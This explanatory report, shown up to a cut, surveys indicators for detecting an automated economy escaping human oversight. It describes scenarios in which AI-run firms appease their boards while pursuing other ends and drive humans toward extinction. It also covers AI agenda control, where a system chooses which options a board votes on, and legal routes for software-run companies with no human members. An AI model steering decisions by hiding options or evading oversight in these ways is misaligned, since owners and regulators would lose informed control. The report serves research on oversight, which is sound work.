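# Early-warning indicators of an automated economy escaping human oversight

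## What it would mean for an automated economy to escape human oversight

The automated economy is the part of the economy in which AI systems and robots do the work and make most of the operating decisions. It could grow very large and do people a great deal of good. But some AI researchers worry that AI-run firms could trade, invest and build faster than anyone can follow, and that by the time people want to change what those firms are doing, they will no longer be able to. In the faster versions of this scenario, the shift takes between several months and a few years.

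Nobody can directly observe an automated economy escaping human oversight while it is happening, which is why people use indicators. An indicator is a quantity that people track over time because changes in it are evidence about something they can't observe directly.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how an automated economy could escape human oversight in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The scenario begins with technology companies selling "management assistant" software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly, and even settle conflicts between colleagues, so they let it. It spreads through nearly every industry and takes over jobs at several levels of management, sometimes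 including the chief executive's. Companies that hold back fall behind, which pushes the rest to automate too.

In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies close deals fastest and can handle the most deals at once. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy, trading with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site and electricity. This group, which Critch calls a production web, needs nothing from other companies. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

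Up to this point, goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies' real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters, which were trained during the early boom to yield productive business practices. Banks with human managers are too slow for the web, so its members switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. Board members, nominally in charge, can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts cannot use antitrust law against the companies, because it depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing the wrong ends, the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Critch's scenario ends in human extinction, as the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen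 that machines can do without.

He then retells the story with different actors. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand more detailed reports until countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones give way. The fastest version involves decentralized autonomous organizations, businesses that exist as software and trade in a digital currency. Five of them operate by day 30. By day 150 they have business arrangements with almost every major company, and construction of their mines and factories starts within six months. Competition to produce drives every version, and it makes little difference who automates what first. This makes it hard to choose which warning signs to monitor. For example, a flight from bank money would be a strong warning sign in the first version but wouldn't appear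 in the version where the banks automate.

One reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes firms always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against them. This objection mostly affects how quickly the web would form. It could still form over twenty years, though far more people would have the chance to notice it.

### Why institutions serve people at all

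*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do, without assuming that AIs plot to take control. Some of the reasons are explicit, such as voting, consumer choice and strikes. The paper argues that the implicit reasons matter more. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so institutions that ruin the people they depend on tend to fail. Pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Nobody has ever seen an economy without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

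Kulveit and colleagues' nearest real-world comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or other outside income. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so it can more easily ignore everyone else. They expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to behave similarly. The comparison may understate the problem, since an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks.

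If AI does the work, households stop earning wages and matter less as customers. People might still live well. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a world in which people keep their wealth but decide less and less. They use "absolute disempowerment" for one in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment comes with fast growth, so GDP would look strong throughout.

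Governments can't be counted on to step in, because companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Citizens also have leverage over a government that depends on their taxes. They lose that leverage if the government instead hands out AI-generated income, which makes them depend on it. This can happen without any AI scheming, because managers and ministers follow their local incentives, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't. The paper explains the mechanism well and calls for metrics of human influence, but it doesn't estimate how far labor's share of income would have to fall before institutions stopped serving people's interests.

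### Would the machines not simply tell their boards?

In the discussion beneath Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why AI chief executives would not explain to their boards where things were heading if each one were aligned, meaning that it did what its owners wanted. Other commenters agreed that the story only works if the AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense, with each failing its own user.

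Critch replied that the board would already have cancelled its meeting with the AI executive. In his scenario, the two hold regular check-ins at first. These slow the company down while rivals move ahead, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, perhaps even though the executive warns against it. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards cannot reach an agreement to do so. Christiano was not satisfied with this reply. He considers a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while drifting away from what they want to be a central example of misalignment.

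Another participant attributed the disagreement to how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and Critch's emphasis on competition looks right. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's diagnosis fits better. Boards stop checking in both accounts, and for someone monitoring the economy, that symptom matters more than which diagnosis is right.

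Christiano also doubted that competition squeezes people out quickly. If the world on average reinvests 99 percent of its income, and one owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human ends, he estimated that the owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, at about a third.) Others pointed out that a handful of governments could force a slowdown and have regulated companies over much smaller matters. Critch remains far more pessimistic. In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50 percent chance, based on his own judgment rather than any measurement, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

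Another doubt is whether owners would lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that states lose a reason to look after citizens whose labor has no economic value, but finds little argument that the leaders of states and top AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI is misaligned. Most shareholders today have never seen the daily business of the companies they own, and shareholders of a firm run by software could still replace that software. Customers could still take their money elsewhere.

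Kulveit and colleagues can answer the point about customers by noting that most people's spending money comes from work. In response to the point about owners, they cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a formal model of whether people and AI can keep benefiting each other as human leverage shrinks, treats the owners' case separately. If AI remains a tool, what happens to everyone else depends on how much the people who control it care about them.

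The critics are right that workers' loss of wages does not by itself show that owners must also lose control of the economy. But if only a few hundred people control it, everyone else has still lost control, and an outsider might find it hard to tell whether anyone is in control at all.

### Human oversight and the oversight gap

The most usable definition of oversight comes from a narrower subject, the use of AI to do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that someone has oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. Human oversight therefore requires both understanding and control. An analyst who can explain why an AI-run fund bought a port does not have oversight if they had no say in the purchase. Neither does a director who can switch everything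 off but doesn't know which system signed last month's contracts, because that control is not informed.

Chan and colleagues call the amount of oversight that a process needs "oversight demand". The oversight gap is what remains after subtracting the oversight that people achieve:

*oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved*

They distinguish oversight capacity from both. Capacity covers the expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools that could go into oversight. It can go unused, since a company may have a good audit department but never ask it to investigate anything.

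These terms apply to ordinary firms with little change. For example, a wholesaler's buyers might sign 200 supply contracts a month, all of which a manager reads. The firm might then hand purchasing to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal, and the agents might sign 20,000 contracts a month. If the manager still reads 200, coverage falls from every contract to one in a hundred, even though the manager works as hard as before.

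Whether the gap has widened by as much depends on how much checking the work needs. If the agents make fewer mistakes than the buyers did, each contract needs less checking. The agents also leave extensive logs, and software can monitor them around the clock in a way that human buyers would not tolerate. Chan and colleagues list such effects for AI research, along with others that widen the gap, such as results too hard for people to follow, fewer people left to check them, staff who no longer know the work well enough to spot an error, and higher stakes per decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a delayed effect. People become experts by doing routine work, so an industry that automates its entry-level jobs also stops training the people who would later check the work.

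Oversight demand can't be measured directly, and a cautious regulator would set it at a different level than an impatient founder would. Chan and colleagues, whose metrics are for AI research, look at changes in demand and don't specify its level. Anyone applying the idea to firms also has to say whose oversight they mean, because a sole owner may perfectly understand and control an automated company that the public, including its regulator, neither understands nor controls.

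### Heavy use, lost jobs, lost control

Monitoring that confuses heavy use of AI with a loss of human oversight will raise alarms over the wrong things. According to a company figure from 2026 that Chan and colleagues cite, AI generates half of the new code at Google. That figure doesn't show whether Google's engineers understand the code and can correct it. Chan and colleagues compare AI-generated code to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly code, and the software still does roughly what they intend.

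Job losses and the loss of human control can occur separately. The owner of a factory without workers may know every machine in it and change the product whenever she likes. An office full of people may have lost control because they approve an AI system's proposals without being able to judge them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes an economy-wide version of this second case, the "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity soars while human control becomes nominal. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, job losses also weaken human control over time, because work is one of the ways people influence institutions. Job losses would then be an early cause of lost control, but a poor measure of how much control people still have.

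*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a review of the debate, found that researchers disagree about the concept of "loss of control". It covers a 2024 paper by Bales that distinguishes domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, from disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. The economic scenario is mostly disenfranchisement. The review also cites Vacek (2023), who considers the desirable amount of control over AI to be limited yet considerable. That seems right for firms too, since a board that delegates purchasing has not lost control if it can find out what the purchasing system does and change it.

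### Leading indicators and "too late"

A leading indicator changes before an event, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same series can be either, depending on the event. For example, labor's share of income is a lagging indicator of layoffs, but it would be a leading indicator of a loss of control if the argument about institutions holds. Tests of what AI systems can do come even earlier, and Chan and colleagues use them as leading indicators of whether AI could take over AI research.

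How much this matters depends on speed. If the change took forty years, people could wait for lagging indicators and argue about them at leisure. If it took a week, no indicator would help. For a change that takes months to a few years, a warning is useful only when

*lead time > measurement delay + time to decide + time for the decision to take effect*

Suppose a statistical office publishes a figure six months after the fact, a legislature needs a year to act on it, and firms get six months to comply. The indicator would then have to move two years before oversight is lost. In Critch's fastest story, the whole process takes only about two years, so the warning would come too late. In his slower stories, where automation removes people from firms over a few years, an indicator that moved near the start could still leave time to act.

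"Too late" here means that people can no longer correct course without unacceptable harm, though an off switch may well still exist. In the version of Critch's story with automated banks, governments could shut the production web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so they leave it running. Correction becomes more harmful as people come to rely on what the automated firms supply, and people's bargaining power shrinks as those firms need less from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* presents a model in which institutions that protect people last only while the losses they impose on AI stay large relative to what the AI can produce. Whoever controls chips and data centers keeps some leverage, but that may be only a small group.

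Nobody knows at what point correcting an automated economy would do more harm than a society could bear. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among their open research questions. The point will differ from place to place. A country that gets most of its food and power from automated firms would reach it sooner than one that could still run its farms and grid by hand.

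## Choosing indicators and judging how observable they are

The point of no return is unknown, so people have to choose indicators that should change before the economy reaches it. Most proposals so far are short lists of statistics that would be useful to have. RAND, a US policy research organization, has gone further by publishing a mathematical model of how people lose control of decisions to AI.

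### What researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four economic metrics: AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and patterns in wealth distribution.

National accounts have no line for AI's share of GDP. They divide income mainly between pay for labor and returns to capital. If a retailer rents an AI purchasing agent, the fee becomes revenue for a software company, which spends some of it on salaries and cloud bills and keeps the rest as profit. Someone has to decide how much of that money counts as AI's, and reasonable people will disagree. The metric on corporate decisions has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what counts as "primarily". Unsupervised spending is closer to what businesses already record, but payment records don't show whether anyone reviewed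 the purchase first. Wealth statistics exist, but wealth also shifts for other reasons, such as rising house prices.

Kulveit and colleagues also ask how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. They leave this as an open research question, and it complicates nearly every proposed indicator.

Some indicators are also tracked publicly. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with related news. Its premise is that human influence may decline as AI's influence grows, which may be true of the economy as a whole but isn't true of every use. A town planner who uses AI to map flood risk gives the AI some influence over where houses go, and probably gains some herself. Another tracker estimates the wages that people lose to AI. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* explains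 that the estimate leaves out new jobs that AI creates, productivity gains and people who find other work. It is therefore a gross figure, which could rise for years while total wages held steady.

One of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs less formally, in a *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*. An early entry covers Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. The government had built Diella with Microsoft, on OpenAI's models, and was already using it as a chatbot to help citizens with online services. The story is striking but hard to use as evidence, because you can't tell from a title what a minister decides, and an AI system with no title that sets welfare payments might matter more.

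*The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) provides the most systematic list of indicators, with data on AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-center electricity and the labor market. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that no single indicator can measure the shift toward an automated economy, because its parts are spread across these areas, and that a single index could hide the differences between them. For instance, an index that averaged AI adoption and robot installations would not change if adoption rose by a fifth and installations fell by a fifth. They keep the adoption figures from Eurostat, the OECD and McKinsey apart because each covers a different population and defines AI use differently. They also separate observations from projections, which helps anyone who later has to defend a warning based on the data.

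Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that none of their data series directly measures how much decision-making firms have handed to AI. Measuring that would require comparable records of which tasks firms delegate, how complete their audit logs are and how often people override the systems, and nobody has such records worldwide. By the count they use, companies invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, which is good evidence that companies expect AI to be useful but almost no evidence about who will be in charge.

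### Decisive coalitions

RAND's model starts from the decision itself. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a choice. The central idea is the decisive coalition. In the usual definition:

*A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer option x to option y, the group chooses x over y, whatever everyone else wants.*

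A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. In a club of three friends who choose films by majority vote, any two friends form a minimal decisive coalition. All three are also decisive, but not minimal, since one could leave and the other two could still choose the film.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle a decision. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, which shows how few members it takes to settle one. The third is the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. Because the metrics depend only on members and rules, people can apply them to a cabinet, a hospital committee or a company board and compare the results.

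In the model, these numbers change in three ways. Under human disenfranchisement, fewer people hold decision-making roles. (Bales used "disenfranchisement" more broadly.) Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and in effect join the group that decides. Under AI agenda control, people still decide, but AI systems shape which options they see.

In Moon and Boudreaux's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This resembles Arrow's theorem in social choice theory. Suppose a finite group ranks three or more options by a rule that works for any mix of preferences, follows the members when they all agree, and ranks any two options using only the members' views on those two. Arrow proved that one member must then be a dictator, whose strict preferences always win. The decisive coalitions are exactly the groups that include the dictator, so the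 only minimal one is the dictator alone. Moon and Boudreaux's last coalition could have more than one member.

People can measure their distance from the end state, but the end state alone is a poor warning sign. A company with a single human owner already has only one minimal coalition, the owner. A board that requires unanimity also has only one, the entire board. Neither has lost any control to AI, so the number of coalitions is informative only alongside who or what belongs to them.

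The claim that the end state is irreversible also needs support from outside the mathematics. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complicated. These are empirical claims that could hold in some companies but not others. Moon and Boudreaux sensibly recommend that organizations test this directly by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to.

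### A board with five seats

A company board with five directors who decide by majority shows how the metrics behave. Any three directors can pass a motion, so the minimal coalitions are the ten possible trios. In this example, AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| AI seats | Trios with only humans | Mixed trios | Trios with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
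| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A motion needs three votes to pass. With two AI directors and three humans, the AI directors need at least one human vote, while the humans can pass a motion by themselves if they all agree. With three AI directors and two humans, the AI directors can pass any motion they all support, even if both humans vote against it, and the humans always need an AI vote.

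An average would hide the importance of the third seat, because the average number of humans in a winning trio falls by the same amount, 0.6, with every seat that passes from a human to an AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure. On this board, a rule that every winning coalition must include a human would mean either allowing at most two AI seats or requiring at least one human vote to pass any motion.

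The minimal coalitions have three members throughout the table, because the number of seats and the voting rule don't change. If the company abolished two human seats and gave their work to software, the size would fall to two, since two of the remaining three directors could pass a motion. If the board let an AI purchasing system approve every contract under a million dollars, the only minimal coalition for those contracts would be that one system. A board can therefore still consist entirely of humans after it has given away most of the company's decisions, so anyone applying the model has to say which class of decisions they are counting.

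Counting seats can also mislead by understating the power of AI directors who think alike. On a board of five, two AI directors that run on the same model might vote the same way every time, and they would then need only one of the three humans to agree. If the humans voted by coin toss, the pair would get its way in 7 votes out of 8. If all five directors voted by independent coin tosses, each would get their way in 11 votes out of 16. The table doesn't show this extra power.

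Counting board seats held by AI has a more basic problem. Company law in many places, including the US state of Delaware, allows only natural persons to be directors, so an official count of AI directors there would stay at zero however much the human directors relied on AI.

### When AI chooses the options

If humans hold all five seats again but an AI system prepares the motions, all ten winning trios are human, so the board's composition looks as healthy as it can. The company could use its spare cash to build a plant, buy a rival or pay a dividend. Two directors prefer the plant, then the rival, then the dividend. Two others prefer the rival, then the dividend, then the plant. The fifth prefers the dividend, then the plant, then the rival.

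If the board votes between the plant and buying the rival, the plant wins three to two. Buying the rival beats the dividend four to one, but the dividend beats the plant three to two, so no option beats both of the others. An AI system that chooses which two options to put to the board can therefore determine the result, even though the directors vote honestly and nobody overrules them. It can leave out the dividend to get the plant, leave out the plant to get the purchase of the rival, or leave out the rival to get the dividend.

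It could get the same three results by choosing the order of the votes, without leaving anything out. If the plant faces the rival first, the plant wins and then loses to the dividend. Starting with a different pair changes the winner.

Preferences don't always form a cycle, and a director who knew all three options could insist on the missing vote. Agenda control is stronger when the directors don't know which options were left out. In Boudreaux's account, people would not know that the options the AI excluded had ever existed. An AI system that picks three suppliers from four hundred might leave out the one that all five directors would have chosen, and the minutes would still record a unanimous human decision.

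Counting the AI system as a member partly fixes this. If a motion can reach the board only through the AI, no coalition can pass anything without it, so each minimal coalition becomes three humans plus the AI, which makes the AI's veto visible. But this works only if whoever is counting knows whether directors can really propose their own motions, and a rule allowing them to do so means little if nobody has used it in two years. It would be more useful for a company to log the options its systems generate and discard, and to count how often the board adopts something that wasn't on the list.

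Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. These are easier to track than coalitions, though an override rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when the AI's recommendations get better and when people stop checking them.

The model fits institutions with members and voting rules, such as boards, committees and legislatures, much better than it fits markets, because someone can list the institutions' decisive coalitions. Markets have no members or voting rules. No vote takes place when thousands of automated firms sign contracts with one another, so an analyst would have to apply the model inside each firm and would miss whatever arises between them. This gap is serious because competition between firms drives Critch's production web.

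### High adoption is not the same as low control

Most of the numbers available today measure AI adoption. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that many proposed metrics of this kind don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. The figure for AI-written code at Google had the same problem.

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI in November 2025, and about 22 percent did in July 2026. The four-point increase could come from bakeries that draft their newsletters with a chatbot or from freight companies that let AI agents sign contracts, and the survey figure would be the same in either case.

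The percentage of firms that report using AI can also miss a loss of control entirely. A firm that already answers yes adds nothing to the figure when it moves from drafting emails with AI to handing all its purchasing to AI. The figure also gives every firm equal weight, whether it is a bakery or a bank. The percentage could level off just as the firms already counted began to delegate serious decisions, so a flat line offers little reassurance.

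The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given industry, and asking whether people can still predict how a system will behave. An artist who can realize a particular vision has more control than someone who types prompts and picks the best picture. In a firm, a researcher could show a purchasing manager fifty past cases and ask which supplier the AI system chose in each. A manager who does no better than chance may be signing contracts that she doesn't understand. Researchers can also look for rubber-stamping, for instance by planting errors that a careful reviewer should catch.

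A more ambitious approach is to measure people's power directly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several formal definitions of power. One of these is POWER, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2021. It is the best result a person could achieve from their present position, averaged over many goals they might have. Calculating it requires assuming which goals are likely. It also does not distinguish control from good luck, since a person who receives riches whatever they do has high POWER but controls nothing. This is a serious flaw for an automated economy, because citizens who live comfortably on income from AI would score well even if they had no say in anything.

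Another measure, called empowerment, comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005). It asks how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

*empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of the mutual information between the action and the later state*

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reveals about another. A panel with eight buttons that each reliably do something different gives its user three bits of empowerment, since 2³ = 8, and one where every button does the same thing gives none. A director whose vote never changes the outcome also gets no empowerment from it, which a count of seats would miss. But *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* points out that empowerment doesn't depend on what the person wants, so a drop in it doesn't show how much they have lost by their own standards. In the forum post's example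 of a related problem, an AI hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The person's actions could now change almost anything, but they don't know how to get what they want.

Neither measure is ready for use on a national economy. To use either one, someone would have to list the actions open to people and predict the results of each, which is already hard for a single board.

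At least one large study has tried to separate disempowering use from ordinary use in real data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, take over the user's moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. They found severe potential for such harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. By this definition, nearly all of this use would count as adoption rather than severe disempowerment. The ratings mostly concern the potential for harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards.

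Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential at a higher rate than average, so asking people whether they are happy with their AI system may be a poor way to track a loss of control. The share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in data from users who submitted feedback, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Different people may have started giving feedback.

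A company could use the same method of reading a sample of what people delegate on its own agents' logs, although corporate purchasing is very different from private chats about relationships.

### Five questions for any indicator

Since every candidate has some flaw, it helps to put the same questions to each. Observability is how well an indicator can be measured in practice, and these five questions give a rough score for it:

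1. Would two measurers agree on the count?
2. Who holds the data?
3. How late does it arrive?
4. How cheaply can someone fake it?
5. Does it rise only when control falls?

Getting analysts to agree on a measurement is harder than it looks. Suppose two analysts each read the same 100 corporate decisions and mark the ones that AI primarily made. Each marks ten, but only five are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 decisions, but on only 5 of the 15 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. An indicator like this could double because a new analyst took over. The usual remedy is a stricter definition, such as counting a decision as AI's only if no person could have seen it before it took effect. This is easier to apply, but it leaves out decisions that people merely rubber-stamp.

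Whether an indicator can be monitored depends on who holds the data. Anthropic holds the transcripts of Claude conversations, so an outsider who doubted Sharma and colleagues' figures couldn't repeat the count without the company's help. Similarly, a firm's record of what its AI agents bought may be complete and accurate but useless to a regulator with no right to ask for it. Data that a public body already collects are therefore very useful, even when they don't measure quite the right thing.

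Both the wait for publication and the length of the period a figure covers reduce an indicator's lead time. An annual survey that covers last year and comes out this October describes a period centered 15 months ago. A monthly figure that comes out two weeks after the month ends describes a period centered about one month ago. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has launched a set of economic dashboards partly because its researchers think lagging indicators are too slow for AI. One dashboard tracks the labor market monthly using anonymized records from the payroll company ADP.

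How hard an indicator is to fake matters most once something depends on it. If a law required a human in every decisive coalition, a company could comply by paying one person to vote as the software advised. Firms can also exaggerate how automated they are. A startup that wants attention from investors may claim that AI runs the whole business when its founders make every important decision. Physical quantities are usually harder to fake than job titles or survey answers, because faking them means buying or hiding something large.

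The fifth question is what the number means, and an indicator can do well on the first four but fail this one. Suppose adoption rises in 95 of every 100 economies that are losing control and in 90 of every 100 that aren't. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that control was slipping should raise that only to about 10.5 percent after seeing adoption rise. If another indicator rose in 60 of every 100 economies that were losing control and in only 10 of every 100 that weren't, seeing it rise should move the same person from 10 percent to 40 percent. These rates are made up, and nobody has real ones because no economy has yet gone through the change. No indicator rises only when control falls, so it is useful to ask what else would make it rise and how often that happens.

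Three of the indicators discussed above show how the scores can come apart:

| | Share of firms using AI | AI seats on boards | Share of adopted motions that AI drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would two measurers agree? | Mostly, if they ask the same question | Yes | Only if companies log their drafts |
| Who holds the data? | The Census Bureau | Company registers | Each company |
| How late does it arrive? | Weeks | Weeks to months | Whenever the company shares it |
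| How cheaply can someone fake it? | Cheaply, but with little reason to | Very cheaply, with a human who votes as told | Cheaply, by having a director retype the draft |
| Does it rise only when control falls? | No | No, and it can stay at zero while control falls | No, since directors may examine the drafts closely |

The drafted motions do worst on the practical questions but come closest to measuring the loss of human oversight. Adding up the answers would be a poor way to choose an indicator, because a number that is public, prompt and honestly reported can still rise whenever business is good, whether or not oversight is weakening.

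## Estimating the share of output from firms with no human decision-makers

The companies in Critch's production web end up with nobody inside them making decisions, so an obvious thing to track is how much of the economy such companies account for. A firm with no human decision-makers is a business in which AI makes all the operating and strategic decisions, whatever names stand in the company register. The indicator is

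*share of output = value added by firms with no human decision-makers ÷ value added by all firms*

Nobody publishes this number. To produce it, a statistical office would have to define "decision-maker", find firms that might have no human ones, audit a sample of those firms and scale up the results.

### Who counts as a decision-maker

A person might count as a decision-maker because a register names them as a director, because they formally approve decisions, or because they actually make them. These tests can give very different results, as a small shop in San Francisco shows.

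Andon Labs, a startup that has AI agents run real businesses to see what goes wrong, opened Andon Market in April 2026. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, and told it to turn a profit. Luna found contractors, chose the merchandise, set the prices and interviewed applicants. Co-founder Lukas Petersson describes this kind of business as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026).

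People run the shop if the test is who appears in the register, because it belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs, or if the test is who formally approves decisions. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes the case of an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Staff at the lab prompted it to look for the policy and to consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

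Judged by who actually made the decisions, the shop is a mixed case. Luna picked the stock, the prices and the new hires. People decided to open a shop, where to put it and how long to rent it for, and they started the process that led to the firing.

The test that fits the indicator's purpose is whether people actually made the firm's decisions, but it also takes the most work to apply because someone has to reconstruct each decision. It is also strict, because a single human decision disqualifies a firm. An office could make the test workable by fixing a period and a list of decisions. For example, a firm might qualify if no person chose or changed its prices, suppliers, staff, borrowing or product lines in the past 12 months. The office should also publish a separate figure for firms that nearly qualify, such as those where people made fewer than one in twenty of the listed decisions,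 since that group would probably grow first.

Firm boundaries also complicate the estimate. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects companies to spin off automated routines into separate legal entities. If a retailer moved its automated purchasing into a subsidiary, the count would gain a firm even though the decisions were made the same way as before. If the retailer kept the purchasing in-house, the count would miss it. Recording each firm's corporate group, and whether people direct the parent company, would at least expose the first error.

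### Value added or revenue

Revenue is easier to find than value added, but adding it up across firms counts some output more than once. Suppose an automated farm sells wheat for $100 to an automated mill, which sells the flour for $160 to an automated bakery, which sells the bread for $250. Their revenues total $510, although customers received $250 worth of bread. Value added avoids this double counting because it subtracts the goods and services a firm buys from other firms from its sales. If the three firms buy nothing else, they add $100, $60 and $90, for a total of $250.

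If three firms that sell to one another merged, their total revenue could fall by half without any change in what they make or who runs them. Revenue would therefore greatly overstate the output of automated firms that trade mostly with one another, and two of them could inflate the figure on purpose by selling the same dataset back and forth.

The choice matters even for one shop. After five months, Andon Market had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* has it "down $62,000", which may be the amount left rather than the amount lost.) Fees for the AI also came to about $20,000, which offsets the revenue even before stock and rent are counted, so the shop's value added is negative.

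The bank balance is an incomplete record too. If the takings were deposited in the account, about $60,000 has left it. The AI fees and five months' rent would use up $57,500 of that, leaving $2,500 for stock, furnishings and wages. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of the bills from elsewhere, so an auditor would also need the parent company's books.

Value added understates some firms' importance. An AI-run investment fund could control billions of dollars in assets while adding little value, so it makes sense to record assets alongside output.

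### What company registers can show

Searching company registers for firms without a human director would turn up little besides clerical errors and companies in breach of the law, because the law mostly rules such firms out. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Section 155 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so other companies can fill the remaining seats.

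These rules make sure someone is answerable for the company, but they don't require that person to make its decisions, and boards routinely delegate the running of companies. Since November 2025, new UK directors have had to verify their identity with the registrar, Companies House. This makes it harder to register an invented director, but a real one can still approve whatever the software proposes without reviewing it.

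Limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible US form, leave fewer records to search. In Delaware, an LLC's owners, called members, can hand its management to another company, and the certificate that creates the LLC doesn't have to name its members or managers. A count of LLCs that no human manages would therefore lack data on most of them.

### Companies without human members or known owners

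The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an LLC could end up with no human members. Someone would form the company, adopt an operating agreement (the contract that governs it) committing it to do whatever the software determines, and then leave. The software wouldn't be a legal person, but the company would be, so the software could in effect own property and sign contracts through it. The main obstacle is that the uniform LLC act, a model law that many US states have adopted, dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern read this as a default that an operating agreement can override.

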